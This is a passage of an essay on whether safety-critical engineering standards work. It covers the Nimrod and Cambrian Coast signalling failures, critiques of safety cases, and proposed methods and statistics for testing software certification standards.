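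The Nimrod is weak evidence against safety cases that meet their requirements, because its own safety case did not. QinetiQ's approval was contrary to the relevant regulations and standards. In *Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230*, one company involved acknowledged and apologised for failings in how it had applied its own procedures. But anyone who checked only for a safety case and an independent adviser's approval would have found both. In a later speech, Haddon-Cave (2017) called this "paper safety" and listed process-only audits among its causes.

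### Speed restrictions lost on the Cambrian Coast

Unlike the first case, the second involved software, and the people who approved it worked more carefully. The Cambrian lines run from Shrewsbury to the west coast of Wales. Since 2011 they have used a European signalling system with no signals beside the track. A computer called the radio block centre (RBC) sends each train permission to proceed and a maximum speed. Equipment on the train displays these to the driver and enforces them. Signallers enter temporary speed restrictions through another system, called GEST, which passes them to the RBC.

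Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB) reconstructed the failure in RAIB's *Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line* (2019):

1. Just after 23:00 on 19 October 2017, a train requested a stretch of track that the RBC had already allocated to another train. The RBC restarted, as its designers had intended for such conflicts. The restart erased the temporary speed restrictions, which the RBC kept in memory that does not survive a reset.
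2. GEST should have reloaded the restrictions automatically but did not. Its screen still showed them all with green flags, meaning that they were in force, and the signallers let trains run again.
3. The next morning, three trains crossed the affected line without their drivers reporting anything. The fourth went through a 30 km/h restriction at about 80 km/h, and its driver reported a fault.

Nobody was hurt, but all seven restrictions were there to give people at level crossings enough time to see a train coming. The fourth train approached one of those crossings at well over twice the permitted speed.

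### The check that shared a fault with the upload

The European specification required the system to enforce speed limits at SIL 4, but GEST met only SIL 2. Its supplier, Ansaldo STS, intended to make up the difference by having signallers compare the restrictions on the screen with a printed list after every restart, before allowing trains to move.

The arithmetic behind such a check is simple. Suppose the automatic upload fails once in a million hours, about the worst rate allowed at SIL 2, and signallers overlook one missing restriction in a hundred. If the two failures are independent, trains run without a restriction at a rate of

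10⁻⁶ × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁸ per hour,

which is on the edge of SIL 4. (The figures are only illustrative.) But the second factor must be the probability that the check fails *when the upload has failed*. If the fault that stops the upload also makes the screen look normal, that probability is close to 1, and the check adds almost nothing.

GEST had such a fault. One part of its program, the "Operation thread", both sent restrictions to the RBC and sent the screen a list of the restrictions the RBC held. When the thread stopped, the RBC received no restrictions, and the screen kept showing the data from before the restart. Alarms monitored the links to the RBC and to the signallers' terminal, but nothing monitored the thread between them. The failure would have left an error message on a screen in an equipment room, where nobody normally worked. Neither the signallers' training nor the user manual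 mentioned such messages.

By October 2017 the system had been in full use for about 58,000 hours. A function that failed dangerously no more than once in 10⁸ hours would have had at most about a 1 in 1,700 chance of failing dangerously in that time. This low probability is weak evidence by itself, because investigators study railways where something has gone wrong. Together with the shared thread, it is strong evidence that the function never reached SIL 4.

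### What the Cambrian documents left out

Ansaldo's designers knew that the signallers' check was essential. RAIB traced that idea through the project's documents to find where the need for independence had disappeared.

| Stage | What the documents covered | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| System requirements | The screen must constantly show the restrictions actually in force | Separate data paths for the upload and the screen |
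| Software requirements | The screen must refresh as messages arrive from the RBC | Separate data paths, and a counterpart to one of the relevant system requirements |
| Hazard log | Data on the screen must always match the data in the RBC | The single thread on which both functions depended |
| Validation | A test of the operators' screen, "test 27" | A test of whether the data still matched, or whether an alert appeared, after a software failure |

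Test 27 did not test what the safety requirement was meant to ensure. The hazard log had a safety requirement, the requirement had a test, and the records linked them, so an assessor checking traceability would have found the chain complete.

This requirements fault was unusual because the log did include the possibility of wrong restrictions on the screen, whereas the vegetable slicer's analyst never imagined the dangerous situation. But nobody wrote down that the remedy worked only if the two data paths were separate. Ansaldo engineers in France wrote the software requirements, and colleagues in Spain designed the program. RAIB thought the Spanish team probably never knew that the paths had to be separate.

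Missing records also limited the investigation. So little of the original design information survived that Ansaldo's successor, Hitachi STS, had to work out how GEST operated from the program itself. The supplier could not produce any written analysis of what would happen if the thread stopped. During the repair, staff deleted GEST's database and let its event log be overwritten because nobody had told them what to keep. Laboratory tests showed that a corrupted database could stop the thread and reproduce the failure, but RAIB could identify this only as the probable cause. It also could not establish why the hazard analysis had overlooked the thread.

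### How the signalling system passed its reviews

GEST came from earlier high-speed rail projects, and much of its safety case for Wales relied on the version for a new line in eastern France. The Cambrian safety report assumed that the French product met its safety requirements and concentrated on the differences between the two. It did not mention that the French design was unfinished.

In France, track maintenance staff at another site managed the restrictions, and they would have had to check the screen whenever the signallers' computer restarted. To spare them this, the French project then moved the restrictions into memory that survives a restart. The change also removed the danger, though that was not its purpose. Ansaldo could have made the same change in Wales but thought it unnecessary because the signallers checked the screen.

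The independent assessor, Lloyd's Register Rail, came close to finding the problem. It noticed that it had never seen a full independent assessment of the French product, raised this as an observation in its most serious category and asked for a report. Ansaldo replied that the product had no safety case of its own because the French railway, SNCF, had not asked for one. Ansaldo instead sent SNCF's review of a document about the whole French signalling system. That review raised five issues about GEST, all of which the French project had closed. Lloyd's Register Rail accepted the review and closed the observation.

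Several other bodies could have caught the fault, but each examined something slightly different.

| Reviewer | Scope of its work | Why the fault got through |
|---|---|---|
| SNCF | Ansaldo's safety analysis of the French system | It reviewed an earlier design for a different railway |
| Lloyd's Register Rail | Safety case documents for the Cambrian project | It accepted SNCF's review and had no instruction to examine GEST's detailed requirements critically |
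| Network Rail's review panel | The safety case and the assessor's findings | The assessor had already closed the observation |
| The body checking conformity with European rules | Parts needed for trains to run across borders | GEST was outside those parts |

Each reviewer could reasonably assume that someone else had looked at GEST in depth. Network Rail, which owned the railway, was in the best position to notice that nobody had. RAIB concluded that Network Rail should have spotted the gaps in the requirements but probably lacked the experience to do so, because this was the first British line to use the technology.

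By RAIB's later reading, GEST therefore did not conform either. The railway standard EN 50129 requires designers to identify single faults that could defeat a safety function. It also provides for a safety case for each reusable product, and GEST had none. Hitachi disputed the second point, arguing that nobody could have written such a safety case because GEST ran on ordinary commercial hardware and software. Fusani and Lami described this kind of disagreement.

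Hitachi's eventual repair, in use since May 2022, copied the French change. Oliver Stewart of the Office of Rail and Road, Britain's rail regulator, described it in a letter to RAIB (Stewart (2024), in *Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line*). Tests showed that the 2017 failure could no longer occur, but testing was not a significant part of the claim for the software's integrity. That claim rested on compliance with newer editions of EN 50126, EN 50128 and EN 50129, the standards that had governed the original project.

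Relying on them again is somewhat circular but defensible, because no practical test could show a SIL 4 failure rate and the new design no longer depends on signallers noticing a fault on a screen. The change in design is still a better reason for confidence than the finding of compliance, because reviewers had also accepted the old system as compliant.

### Why nobody challenged the documents

On both projects, most of the people involved gained by finishing, and nobody was immediately rewarded for finding one more hazard. BAE Systems could hand over its work, the MoD team could close a task while cutting costs, and an adviser that refused to sign would have delayed its customer.

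Money is probably not the whole explanation. Gleirscher and Nyokabi (2018), in *Safety Practice and its Practitioners*, surveyed 124 people who worked on safety-critical systems and found no evidence that safety is typically a question of costs and benefits. The answers suggested that safety decisions depend mainly on expert opinion and memory of earlier projects. Such memory is often useful, but it misled people in both cases. The Nimrod had flown for 30 years and GEST had a French predecessor, so each seemed to need less scrutiny than a new design.

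The volume of material makes scrutiny harder. *Safety Case Development* warns that in a large system, detailed analysis can obscure the main argument. Without good tools, only careful human review can keep the documents consistent. Gleirscher and Nyokabi cite interviews with 14 practitioners who had to work out how changes to a system would affect its safety. The interviewees felt overwhelmed by the information and struggled to trust earlier analyses.

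Some of that material may be what the safety researchers Drew Rae and David Provan call *safety clutter*, work done in the name of safety that contributes nothing to achieving or demonstrating it. Clutter is easy to add after an accident and hard to remove, since a manager who abolishes a form may be blamed for the next accident. It can also do harm by taking up time that a reviewer might have spent reading about the duct.

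Reviewers also tend to see what they expect. A review provides evidence only if it could have come out differently, which a Bayesian calculation makes clear:

odds of safety after approval = odds before × P(approval if safe) / P(approval if dangerous)

Suppose a customer thinks a system is four times as likely to be safe as dangerous. A careful reviewer approves 95 percent of safe systems and 20 percent of dangerous ones, so approval raises the odds of safety from 4:1 to 19:1, or the probability from 80 to 95 percent. If the reviewer approves everything, the customer should remain at 80 percent. Someone who signs without reading is much like the reviewer who approves everything, however well qualified they are. Drew Rae and Rob Alexander have called this problem *probative blindness*, meaning that a safety activity makes people more confident without giving them any information about the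 danger.

The signallers did their check properly, but it had the same weakness. With the Operation thread stopped, the screen showed green flags whether or not the RBC held the restrictions, so the check could not have revealed that any were missing.

Finally, the people who knew the system best often did not write the safety documents. The MoD team did not involve enough of the Nimrod's operators in the first two phases, and the French and Spanish engineers shared a specification but not the reasoning behind it. A document written late for inspectors has a similar problem, because the designers have already made their decisions by then.

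### Comparing desired, required and observed practice

These mechanisms are plausible, but two failures cannot show how widespread they are. Researchers at the University of York have developed a way to look for them in ordinary projects. *Understanding safety engineering practice* (Osborne, Hawkins and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between practice as *desired* (what would make the product safe), as *required* (by a published standard or a company's own procedures) and as *observed* (what engineers do). An ordinary audit compares only observed practice with required practice, so it can miss a bad procedure that everyone follows and penalise engineers who have improved on one.

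For each version of practice, an analyst draws a diagram of the activities, the documents each one uses and produces, and the people, methods and deadlines involved. The analyst then compares the diagrams in pairs, marking each link green for full agreement, amber for partial agreement or red for none, and interviews staff about the differences. Osborne and colleagues prefer watching engineers at work to relying on interviews, because people may describe their work selectively.

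Osborne and colleagues tried the method on a project developing safety-critical software for a British military aircraft. The project had adopted a set of general principles as its desired practice. The first is that software safety requirements must address the software's contribution to the system's hazards. They turned this principle into seven criteria and compared them with ARP 4754A, the aviation guideline for developing aircraft systems, and its companion documents.

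They judged that the guideline fully met only one of the seven, a description of the intended operating environment. They found no clear mapping from hazards to safety requirements at any level of the design. The guideline also included no activity to produce some documents that seemed important. For instance, it lists a description of the system and its environment as an input to checking the requirements but does not specify who writes it or when, so a team could follow the guideline and still write the description at the end, for the inspectors.

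The published results only compare a standard with an ideal, so they do not show what the project's engineers did or whether the aircraft's software was unsafe. Osborne and colleagues accept that a standard may reasonably leave details to company procedures. The results also depend on the ideal chosen, which was a set of principles Hawkins had helped to write. Someone with a different idea of good practice might have judged the guideline less harshly.

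Osborne's doctoral thesis, *Identifying Effective Improvements to Software Safety Practice* (2024), extended the work to one organisation's procedures and the observed practice of its engineers. Osborne argues that decades of attempted improvements seem to have been largely ineffective, perhaps because people proposed remedies before establishing what was wrong. Osborne acknowledges that some of the evidence for this is anecdotal, and so far the method is mainly useful for collecting better evidence.

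### Leveson's criticism of safety cases

Nancy Leveson, who co-wrote the satellite study on test coverage, objected to safety cases on more general grounds in 2011. Her main concern was *confirmation bias*, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. Engineers who have to argue that a system is safe will tend to collect reasons to think so. Leveson wanted them to look instead for ways the system could cause harm. The Nimrod fits her argument well, because people considered it "safe anyway".

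She also questioned whether safety cases work as a regulatory tool. Sujan (2016) cites her paper among studies suggesting a lack of evidence for their effectiveness, and reports the complaint that poor safety cases encourage a "tick-box" approach. Sujan also reports that supporters value safety cases because, in industries such as petrochemicals, they are an accepted way for a company to show a regulator that it is disciplined in managing risk.

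Wilkinson, in a review on the website of the US Chemical Safety Board, replied that Leveson had not shown that safety cases fail and that her criticism conflicted with published data, including data from the North Sea, where offshore oil and gas operators must produce safety cases. He also found her paper somewhat unbalanced because it gave so much space to the Nimrod. He agreed that it contained useful reminders of the method's limits, and noted that Leveson had not set out to prove that safety cases are useless to regulators.

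Wilkinson is right that one notorious failure cannot settle whether safety cases work. North Sea data cannot easily settle it either, because many other things affect offshore accident rates. Supporters of safety cases have acknowledged that their support rests largely on argument. Habli, Hawkins and Alexander (2021) write in *Safety Cases* that proponents have justified the method with theories of reasoning and "plausible, common-sense arguments". The tables of techniques in IEC 61508 are justified in much the same way.

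The concern about bias is stronger, but it also applies to DO-178C, since a developer completing its objectives wants to find that the software passes. A safety case at least sets out the argument, so a sceptical reader can challenge a particular claim. The practical remedy is to appoint such a reader, with enough time to review the case and the authority to withhold approval.

Haddon-Cave recommended reforming safety cases rather than abolishing them. He called the Nimrod safety case the best opportunity to catch the aircraft's design flaws and concluded that a competent one would have prevented the accident. He wanted the ministry to write its own safety cases and rename them "Risk Cases", so that writers would start by looking for danger, much as Leveson advised. According to Risktec's *The folly of 'paper safety'*, the new documents were to be succinct, home-grown, accessible, proportionate,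 easy to understand and "document-lite".

The armed forces kept the name "safety case" but adopted some of the lessons. The Military Aviation Authority's manual on safety cases, *MASSC*, has a chapter on common pitfalls that draws on the Nimrod. It also treats compliance with regulations as one of five parts of a safety case, alongside others such as the hazards managed and the confidence the case deserves.

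### What good safety documents achieve

In both failures, the documents contained a warning. BAE Systems had recorded the duct fire as an open hazard, and anyone who read that entry could have asked why the aircraft was still flying with it unresolved. Lloyd's Register Rail found the gap in GEST's assessment because it expected a particular report and could not find one. Both problems would have been harder to see without a hazard log or a list of expected documents, but these records are useful only if somebody has to act on the unfinished work they show before the system enters service.

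Good documents also let people check an old decision when circumstances change. After the Cambrian incident, the operator of HS1, the high-speed line between London and the Channel Tunnel, had to consider whether its own system could fail in the same way. Its answer, which Stewart reproduces, traces a speed restriction through each part of the system. HS1 stores restrictions in the equipment that controls the track, and after a restart the signallers' display reads them from there. Staff can also set some restrictions with padlocked switches beside the line. An outsider can see from this description why a restart should not erase a restriction, and can test the claim by restarting the equipment.

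The Cambrian documents needed a similar explanation of the signallers' check. An additional requirement that the screen get its data by a route independent of the upload would have given the Spanish programmers a reason to separate the two functions. It would also have given the testers a specific requirement to test, for example by stopping the Operation thread and checking whether the flags stayed green.

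## The 2014 workshop on how to test whether a standard works

The inquiries into the Nimrod and the Cambrian railway explained two failures in detail, but they could not show whether standards make such failures rarer. Showing that requires a comparison, and researchers were already looking for one in the 1990s.

### The earlier search for evidence

Fenton and Neil (1998), in *A Strategy for Improving Safety Related Software Engineering Standards*, called a standard effective if its proper use improves the resulting software cost-effectively. They came across more than 250 software engineering standards, but after searching the literature and carrying out a few studies of companies' own standards, they found no evidence that any existing standard met this criterion. They were more worried that committees generally wrote standards in a way that made it impossible to tell whether they met it.

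They illustrated the problem by comparing a British standard for pushchairs, BS 4792, with a British defence standard for safety-critical software, Def Stan 00-55.

| Type of requirement | Pushchairs | Software |
|---|---|---|
| Process (how people do the work) | 0 | 88 |
| Resources, such as staff and tools | 0 | 13 |
| Internal properties of the product | 17 | 14 |
| External properties, such as safety in use | 11 | 0 |
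| Total | 28 | 115 |

An assessor can check a pushchair objectively against all 28 requirements, and each requirement has a known link to safety. The draft of IEC 61508 required source code to be "readable, understandable, and testable", but an assessor can only give an opinion on whether it is. Pushchairs also resemble one another, so experience with old ones is a good guide to new ones. Fenton and Neil accepted that most software was too novel to be judged from past experience in this way, and wanted standards to state their predictions explicitly. For example, a committee would recommend an independent organisation for SIL 4 only if its members believed that this raised the chance of reaching the target. The standard should then include a method for assessors to estimate that chance.

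Nine years later, a committee of the US National Academies reported in *Software for Dependable Systems* (National Research Council, 2007) that evidence for existing certification schemes was still "hard to come by". The report relied partly on the C-130J comparison of Level A and Level B code, which cannot support a conclusion about MC/DC. It also cited a survey in which 59 percent of respondents said that MC/DC testing rarely revealed errors and 12 percent said it never did. The survey recorded opinions, and engineers cannot easily tell which errors they would have missed without the tests.

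In one study of fatal accidents, also cited in the report, only 3 percent of the failures caused by software developers' mistakes came from code that departed from its specification. This is another reason to think that the rarity of such faults in airliners may owe less to DO-178B than it seems.

### The Common Criteria

The committee criticized the Common Criteria most harshly. This is an international scheme for certifying the security of computer products. Security is easier to study than safety in one respect, because people publish the vulnerabilities they find and anyone can count them.

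The scheme has seven levels of assurance, and most commercial products go no higher than the fourth. According to the National Research Council, a vendor typically hires a contractor to write the required documents from whatever records exist, and may exclude troublesome features from the evaluation. A separate team then reads the documents and reviews the tests. A product can pass even if the evaluators do not understand in depth how it works.

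Microsoft's Windows 2000 passed at the fourth level after an evaluation that cost many millions of dollars and ended about three years after the product's release. Microsoft added other measures while developing the next server version, Windows Server 2003, including static analysis and a systematic study of possible attacks. It had about half as many critical vulnerabilities in the field as its certified predecessor before anyone had evaluated it. The committee also cited a comparison of databases in which a product that had passed several evaluations had a higher vulnerability rate than one that had passed none.

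These comparisons show that a certificate does not guarantee fewer vulnerabilities. They are weaker evidence on whether evaluation helps, because nobody knows how Windows 2000 would have fared without it, and attackers may have been more interested in one database than the other. One committee member had also taken part in the Windows work at Microsoft.

The committee's explanation is more persuasive than its examples. Evaluators concentrated on security features, such as access controls, while attackers could exploit a coding error anywhere in the product. The committee compared this to judging a building's security by inspecting its door locks.

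### The unplanned experiment

On 13 May 2014, Graydon and Holloway held a workshop alongside the European Dependable Computing Conference to work out how researchers could better test whether software safety standards work. As far as they knew, it was the first workshop devoted to assessing this rigorously.

They called reliance on an untested standard an *unplanned experiment*. Developers build the software and learn only later whether the systems containing it are safe. Because nobody decides beforehand which data to collect, even years of use may not show whether the standard helped.

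Researchers have to decide what "works" means before they can plan the experiment. Graydon and Holloway distinguished four meanings. The table lists each one with a possible test.

| A standard works if it... | Possible test | What a good result would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Limits the uncertainty about whether software is safe or correct | Count the dangerous faults left in conformant products | Whether the result holds for new kinds of product |
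| Prevents particular known mistakes | See whether those mistakes become rarer | Whether other mistakes matter more |
| Makes developers more competent, or keeps incompetent ones out | Compare the work of developers with and without experience of the standard | Whether any given product is safe |
| Gives certifiers the power to demand improvements | Record the changes they obtain before approving a product | Whether they notice the worst dangers |

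A standard can work in one sense and fail in another. When an assessor rejected the worst program on the C-130J, DO-178B worked as a tool for certifiers, but the rejection is little evidence of what faults remained in the programs that passed. Graydon and Holloway thought the first meaning of "works" was the most relevant to deciding whether to put a system into service, but they also judged that too little was known to say whether any standard works in that sense.

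A study that showed only that one standard is better than another, and not by how much, would not help a regulator decide whether the better one is worth its cost. How well a standard works can also depend on the product. DO-178C sets its levels by the effect of a failure on an aircraft and its occupants, but for a drone the main danger may be a collision with an aircraft that carries people.

### What to study, and how

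Researchers can study a standard's text, its application or the usual *recipe* for meeting it. The text is the easiest to study, since one person can look for ambiguities and missing steps without asking any company for data. But companies may apply a standard very differently from how a reader would expect, especially if it is broad enough to cover both soldiers' personal equipment and aircraft carriers.

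Studying the standard as companies apply it captures everything that affects the result, including lenient assessors. But the companies own the records and may not share them for fear of helping a competitor or a claimant. Even if they do, the records may be hard to compare, because one company may have counted only the defects found after its first round of tests while another counted them all.

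A recipe is a combination of methods, such as layered requirements, traceability reviews and several stages of testing. Findings about a recipe apply wherever developers use it, but they can mislead if part of the benefit comes from something else. For instance, developers may work more carefully when they expect an outside audit. A company that copied the recipe without the audit would then get worse results than the study suggested.

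Graydon and Holloway also described four strategies for the assessment itself.

| Strategy | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Measure the overall effect | Compare dangerous defects under two standards | Accidents are rare, and the industries may differ in other ways |
| Assess the parts | Run an experiment on one required technique | Techniques may work differently in combination |
| Test necessary conditions | Ask whether assessors interpret a requirement alike | Passing does not show that the standard works |
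| Check past problems | See whether a new rule reduces missed deadlines | The rule may create problems that nobody is counting |

Fusani and Lami proposed testing one necessary condition, whether assessors can judge conformance reliably. There was already some evidence that they could not. In the survey cited by the National Research Council, 76 percent of respondents acknowledged inconsistency between the authorities that approve aircraft software. Regulators responded with more guidance and special training, and the council thought practice had become more uniform. Greater consistency removed an obstacle, but assessors could still agree to approve a dangerous system.

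Daniels gave an example that fits the strategy of checking past problems. Most of the "blue screen" crashes in Microsoft Windows came from faulty device drivers written by other companies. These crashes became much rarer after Microsoft introduced tools based on formal methods to check drivers. A large fall in one kind of failure, soon after a remedy aimed at it, is good evidence that the remedy helped, though other improvements over the same period may also have contributed.

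### "Conformant implies correct" as a theorem

In *A formal experiment to assess the efficacy of certification standards* (2014), Virginie Wiels, a specialist in formal methods at the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, asked what it would take to prove the theorem "if a software conforms to a standard, then it is correct". She did not think a proof was possible, but expected the attempt to clarify the problem.

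She treated certification as an *abstraction*, a simplified version of something too complicated to check directly. For example, an engineer who needs to know whether a calculation can ever give a negative result can keep only the signs of the numbers instead of trying every pair. A negative times a negative is always positive, so one check covers every pair of negative numbers.

The signs of a positive and a negative number do not determine the sign of their sum, so a *sound* abstraction that tracks only signs must allow for either result. This may raise a false alarm if the actual numbers never add up to less than zero, but it will never miss a real error. An abstraction that always returned "positive" would be unsound because it would miss negative sums.

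DO-178 replaces the question "does this software execute correctly?" with questions about its requirements, design, code and tests. Wiels asked whether this abstraction is sound, whether people can carry it out in practice and whether it is precise enough to avoid many false alarms. She thought it did well on practicality and precision. Companies complete the work, although it is expensive at the highest levels, and they do not complain about having to fix harmless problems.

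The standard fails on soundness because people have found bugs in certified software, and each bug is a counterexample to the theorem that software meeting the objectives is correct. Wiels pointed out that the objectives themselves may leave a gap, or they may be sufficient and the developers did not meet them thoroughly. Telling these explanations apart would require formally defining each objective and "correct", then proving that meeting the objectives implies correctness.

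If the objectives have a gap, the committee should change the standard, but if developers are not meeting them, assessors should be stricter. Without this distinction, a defender of any standard can explain away each failure by saying that the product did not conform, as investigators later concluded about the Cambrian signalling system. The theorem covers only correctness, which Wiels took to mean meeting the system requirements, so even a complete proof would not have prevented the 737 MAX crashes.

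### Probability in place of proof

In *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014) built a theory of certification on a weaker claim, that conformant software is *probably* free of serious faults. They argued that nobody can judge a standard for critical software by counting failures, because software of the required quality should have none. They drew instead on Rushby's idea that meeting more objectives makes a program more likely to be free of serious faults. If *p* is the assessor's confidence that the program is fault-free, the chance of flying without a failure never falls below *p*, however many flights follow, as in the reasoning about clean runs of a control module.

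A manufacturer may complete only about 1,000 test flights before certification, while the Airbus A320 family had made more than 62 million flights by 2014. Rushby and colleagues argued that a regulator initially needs only enough confidence for, say, the first six months, when few aircraft are flying. If there are no failures in that time, that record supports confidence in the next six months with a larger fleet. Suppose the assessor is initially 90 percent sure that the program is fault-free, and the fleet completes a tenth of its planned flights without a failure. The chance of completing the rest without one is then at least about 93 percent, however often a faulty program would fail.

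According to the theory, regulators could behave reasonably without proof, provided they can justify *p*. Rushby and colleagues suggested two ways to estimate it. One was to ask certifiers how many of 100 systems that had met a given group of objectives might ever fail because of a fault those objectives should exclude. The other was to count how many such systems had flown without such a failure. They acknowledged that certifiers may simply repeat their faith in the standard, and that a count depends on people's ability to recognise a software failure.

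In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (2014), Rob Ashmore thought that methods for quantifying reliability would not suit every program, so a standard was unlikely to require them. He argued that developers who ignore these methods where they are suitable may miss chances to reduce risk.

The workshop's keynote speaker, McDermid (2014), also gave up on accident counts. *Nothing is Certain but Doubt and Tests* proposed asking whether the higher levels in a standard reduce uncertainty more than the lower ones do. A researcher would write out the argument behind each level and list what could undermine it. For example, tests may show that software meets its safety requirements, but that evidence holds only if no error, such as a division by zero, stops the program while it runs. A review could address that doubt, and a static analysis tool might address it better.

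McDermid suggested starting with expert review, then running experiments with students, and using company data only if the earlier results justified it. He suspected that the railway standard EN 50128 would fail. A failure would be informative, because nobody should pay for a higher level that removes no additional doubts. A pass would be less informative, because an argument can satisfy experts and still be wrong about the product.

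### Experiments on a technique and on a program

Habli and Rae (2014), in *Formalism of Requirements for Safety-Critical Software*, designed an experiment on a single practice. Many case studies show that engineers find mistakes when they rewrite informal requirements in a more formal notation. Standards encourage the practice for that reason, but the notation may not be the cause. Habli and Rae listed five possible explanations:

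- The notation is more precise.
- Rewriting the requirements in any new form exposes mistakes.
- The people who use formal methods are experts.
- They spend more time on the requirements.
- They have better tools.

Volunteers would rewrite a set of requirements and report the problems they found. The researchers would vary the notation, how far it differs from the original, the volunteers' expertise, the time allowed and the tools. If people find more problems when one factor is increased, whatever the level of the others, that factor is probably a cause of the improvement. Medical researchers reason the same way about drug doses.

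Unlike the C-130J language comparison, this design could separate the effect of SPARK from the care of the people who used it, but it would need many volunteers. Five factors with only two settings each give 32 combinations, so ten people per combination would mean 320 people. Habli and Rae did not know how many would be enough and proposed starting with students. They also wanted a supporter of each explanation to agree beforehand that the test was fair, which would make an unwelcome result harder to dismiss.

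Their design cannot show the effect of a whole standard. If the benefit comes from combining the practices, or just from having a defined set of them, experiments on single practices will not detect it.

Daniels proposed comparing the levels of DO-178B by applying them to the same existing open-source program, such as the encryption library OpenSSL. One team would verify it to Level D. Another would verify it to Level C and then do the extra work for Level B and Level A in turn. The researchers would compare the defects found with the effort spent. Daniels would have preferred to compare the service records of software at each level, but he doubted that companies would release the data or even had it.

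Using one program removes the differences between products that distort most comparisons. The second team's results would also show what each step beyond Level C adds, including the step from Level B to Level A that caused the argument over the C-130J. The effect of the step from Level D to Level C would be less clear, because a difference in results could come from the teams.

The experiment would count the defects that verification finds, but passengers are exposed to the ones it misses. Researchers could estimate the missed defects by planting known faults, or by using an old version of OpenSSL and checking the results against faults that users have reported since. The experiment would also leave out the standard's influence on how developers write code. In a real project, they know from the start that they will have to meet the objectives, and may write simpler code as a result.

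### How many hours a comparison would take

The obvious alternative is to wait and count dangerous failures. Suppose software built to a good standard fails dangerously at a rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour, the upper limit for SIL 3, and software built to a standard half as good fails at 2 × 10⁻⁷. Both rates are invented. Researchers observe each group for the same number of hours. They accept a 5 percent risk of reporting a difference when there is none, and want an 80 percent chance of detecting the twofold difference.

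If the standards were equally good, each failure would be equally likely to come from either group. With these rates, two-thirds of the failures come from the weaker standard. The researchers therefore need enough failures to distinguish a share of two-thirds from a share of one-half:

N ≈ [(1.96 × √(1/2 × 1/2) + 0.84 × √(2/3 × 1/3)) / (2/3 − 1/2)]² ≈ 68.

The values 1.96 and 0.84 are the points on the normal distribution that correspond to the 5 percent risk and the 80 percent chance. About 23 of the 68 failures would occur under the good standard. At a rate of 10⁻⁷ failures per hour, 23 failures would take about 230 million hours, and the other group has to run for just as long.

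| Failure rate under the good standard, per hour | Hours needed under each standard | Time with 10,000 machines per standard, running continuously |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ | 2.3 million | 9 days |
| 10⁻⁶ | 23 million | 3 months |
| 10⁻⁷ | 230 million | 2.6 years |
| 10⁻⁸ | 2.3 billion | 26 years |
| 10⁻⁹ | 23 billion | 260 years |

The last row applies to airliners. If 22,000 jets each flew 3,000 hours a year, with half following one standard and half the other, the comparison would take nearly 700 years.

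Even these figures are optimistic, because they treat each failure as independent. Ten thousand machines that run the same program share its faults, so one fault in one product could cause all 68 failures. Researchers would need many different products as well as many hours to learn about a standard.

Counting defects is much quicker. Stroud's analysts found 0.07 significant issues per thousand lines in the control modules. If a standard half as good left 0.14, then by the same formula researchers would need about 325,000 lines under each standard, or two to three systems of that size. In practice they would need more, because Daniels warned that defects tend to cluster, and a study of three systems might mostly measure differences between the three teams. A study of a few dozen systems is feasible if companies cooperate. The analysts would have to count only serious defects that remained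 after verification was complete. German's figures for the C-130J were not limited in this way.

### Since the workshop

Graydon and Holloway suggested ways to get the data and the volunteers. A trusted broker could collect and anonymize companies' records, then pass them to researchers. Employers could let engineers serve as experimental subjects, much as they already let them review papers. Graydon and Holloway also asked standards committees to define what it would mean for their standards to work.

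Neither Daniels's experiment nor Habli and Rae's seems to have led to published results. *Design Dimensions for Software Certification* (2019), a study based partly on interviews with 18 experts on DO-178C and the Common Criteria, quotes a critic who called the effectiveness of DO-178C "superstition, not science or engineering". The critic is right that the experiments are missing, but "superstition" is too strong, because airliner software has rarely failed to meet its requirements.

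Researchers have made more progress with the Common Criteria, where the data are public. *sec-certs* (2023) presents software that extracts information from tens of thousands of certification documents and matches certified products with a US government database of vulnerabilities. Some products with high assurance levels had critical flaws, including flaws that let attackers recover private encryption keys. The paper also identifies security requirements associated with fewer and less severe vulnerabilities.

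This result is more useful than the comparison of two versions of Windows because it covers many products and indicates which parts of certification might matter, but it is still a correlation. Smart-card makers, for example, have favoured the higher assurance levels, and smart cards differ from operating systems in many ways besides certification. More people also look for flaws in popular products. Still, the study shows that such comparisons are possible when certificates and failures are both on record.

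### Workplace safety certificates and injuries

Outside software, several certification schemes have enough data for a direct test. OHSAS 18001 was an international standard for managing health and safety at work, and the basis for its successor, ISO 45001. Like most software standards, it required organisations to adopt certain processes but set no limit on harm.

*Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?* (Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel, 2024) combined certification records from 1995 to 2016 with US government data on injuries at individual workplaces. Certified workplaces were safer, partly because the standard attracted workplaces that already had fewer injuries than comparable ones. This *self-selection* could make a useless certificate look effective.

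To correct for it, they used two methods together. The first, *matching*, pairs each certified workplace with uncertified ones estimated to be about as likely to seek certification. The second, *difference-in-differences*, compares how the two groups changed over time. If injuries fell from 10 a year to 7 at certified workplaces and from 10 to 9 at matched ones, two of the three injuries avoided would count as the effect of certification. The third would probably have been avoided anyway.

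On this basis, Viswanathan and colleagues estimated that certification reduced injuries and illnesses by 20 percent. The estimate assumes that the groups would otherwise have changed in the same way. If a company hired a safety manager who both sought the certificate and repaired the machines, the estimated effect of certification would include injuries prevented by the repairs.

In an earlier study, *OHSAS 18001 certification and operating performance*, Lo, Pagell and colleagues (2014) also found that safety improved after certification at 211 US manufacturers. It improved more where operations were complex and tightly coupled, so that a problem in one part could quickly affect others. Much safety-critical software is also complex and tightly coupled, so the finding is suggestive, though a factory's management system is very different from a program's source code. A comparison of three certified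 companies in Iran with three uncertified ones did not confirm any benefit, but six companies are too few to rule out an effect of 20 percent.

Random assignment deals with self-selection better than any statistical correction. California's workplace safety agency chose some sites for inspection at random, so careful employers could not volunteer for the inspected group. Two of the researchers behind the later OHSAS study helped to analyse the results and, according to ISHN's *Study* (2012), concluded that inspections improved safety without causing job losses. The experiment tested enforcement, so it supports the idea that a standard can work by giving someone the authority to demand improvements.

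### Cyber Essentials and insurance claims

Britain's Cyber Essentials scheme certifies that an organisation has five basic kinds of protection against common internet attacks. For the basic certificate, organisations assess themselves and a certifying body checks their answers. A higher grade includes independent tests.

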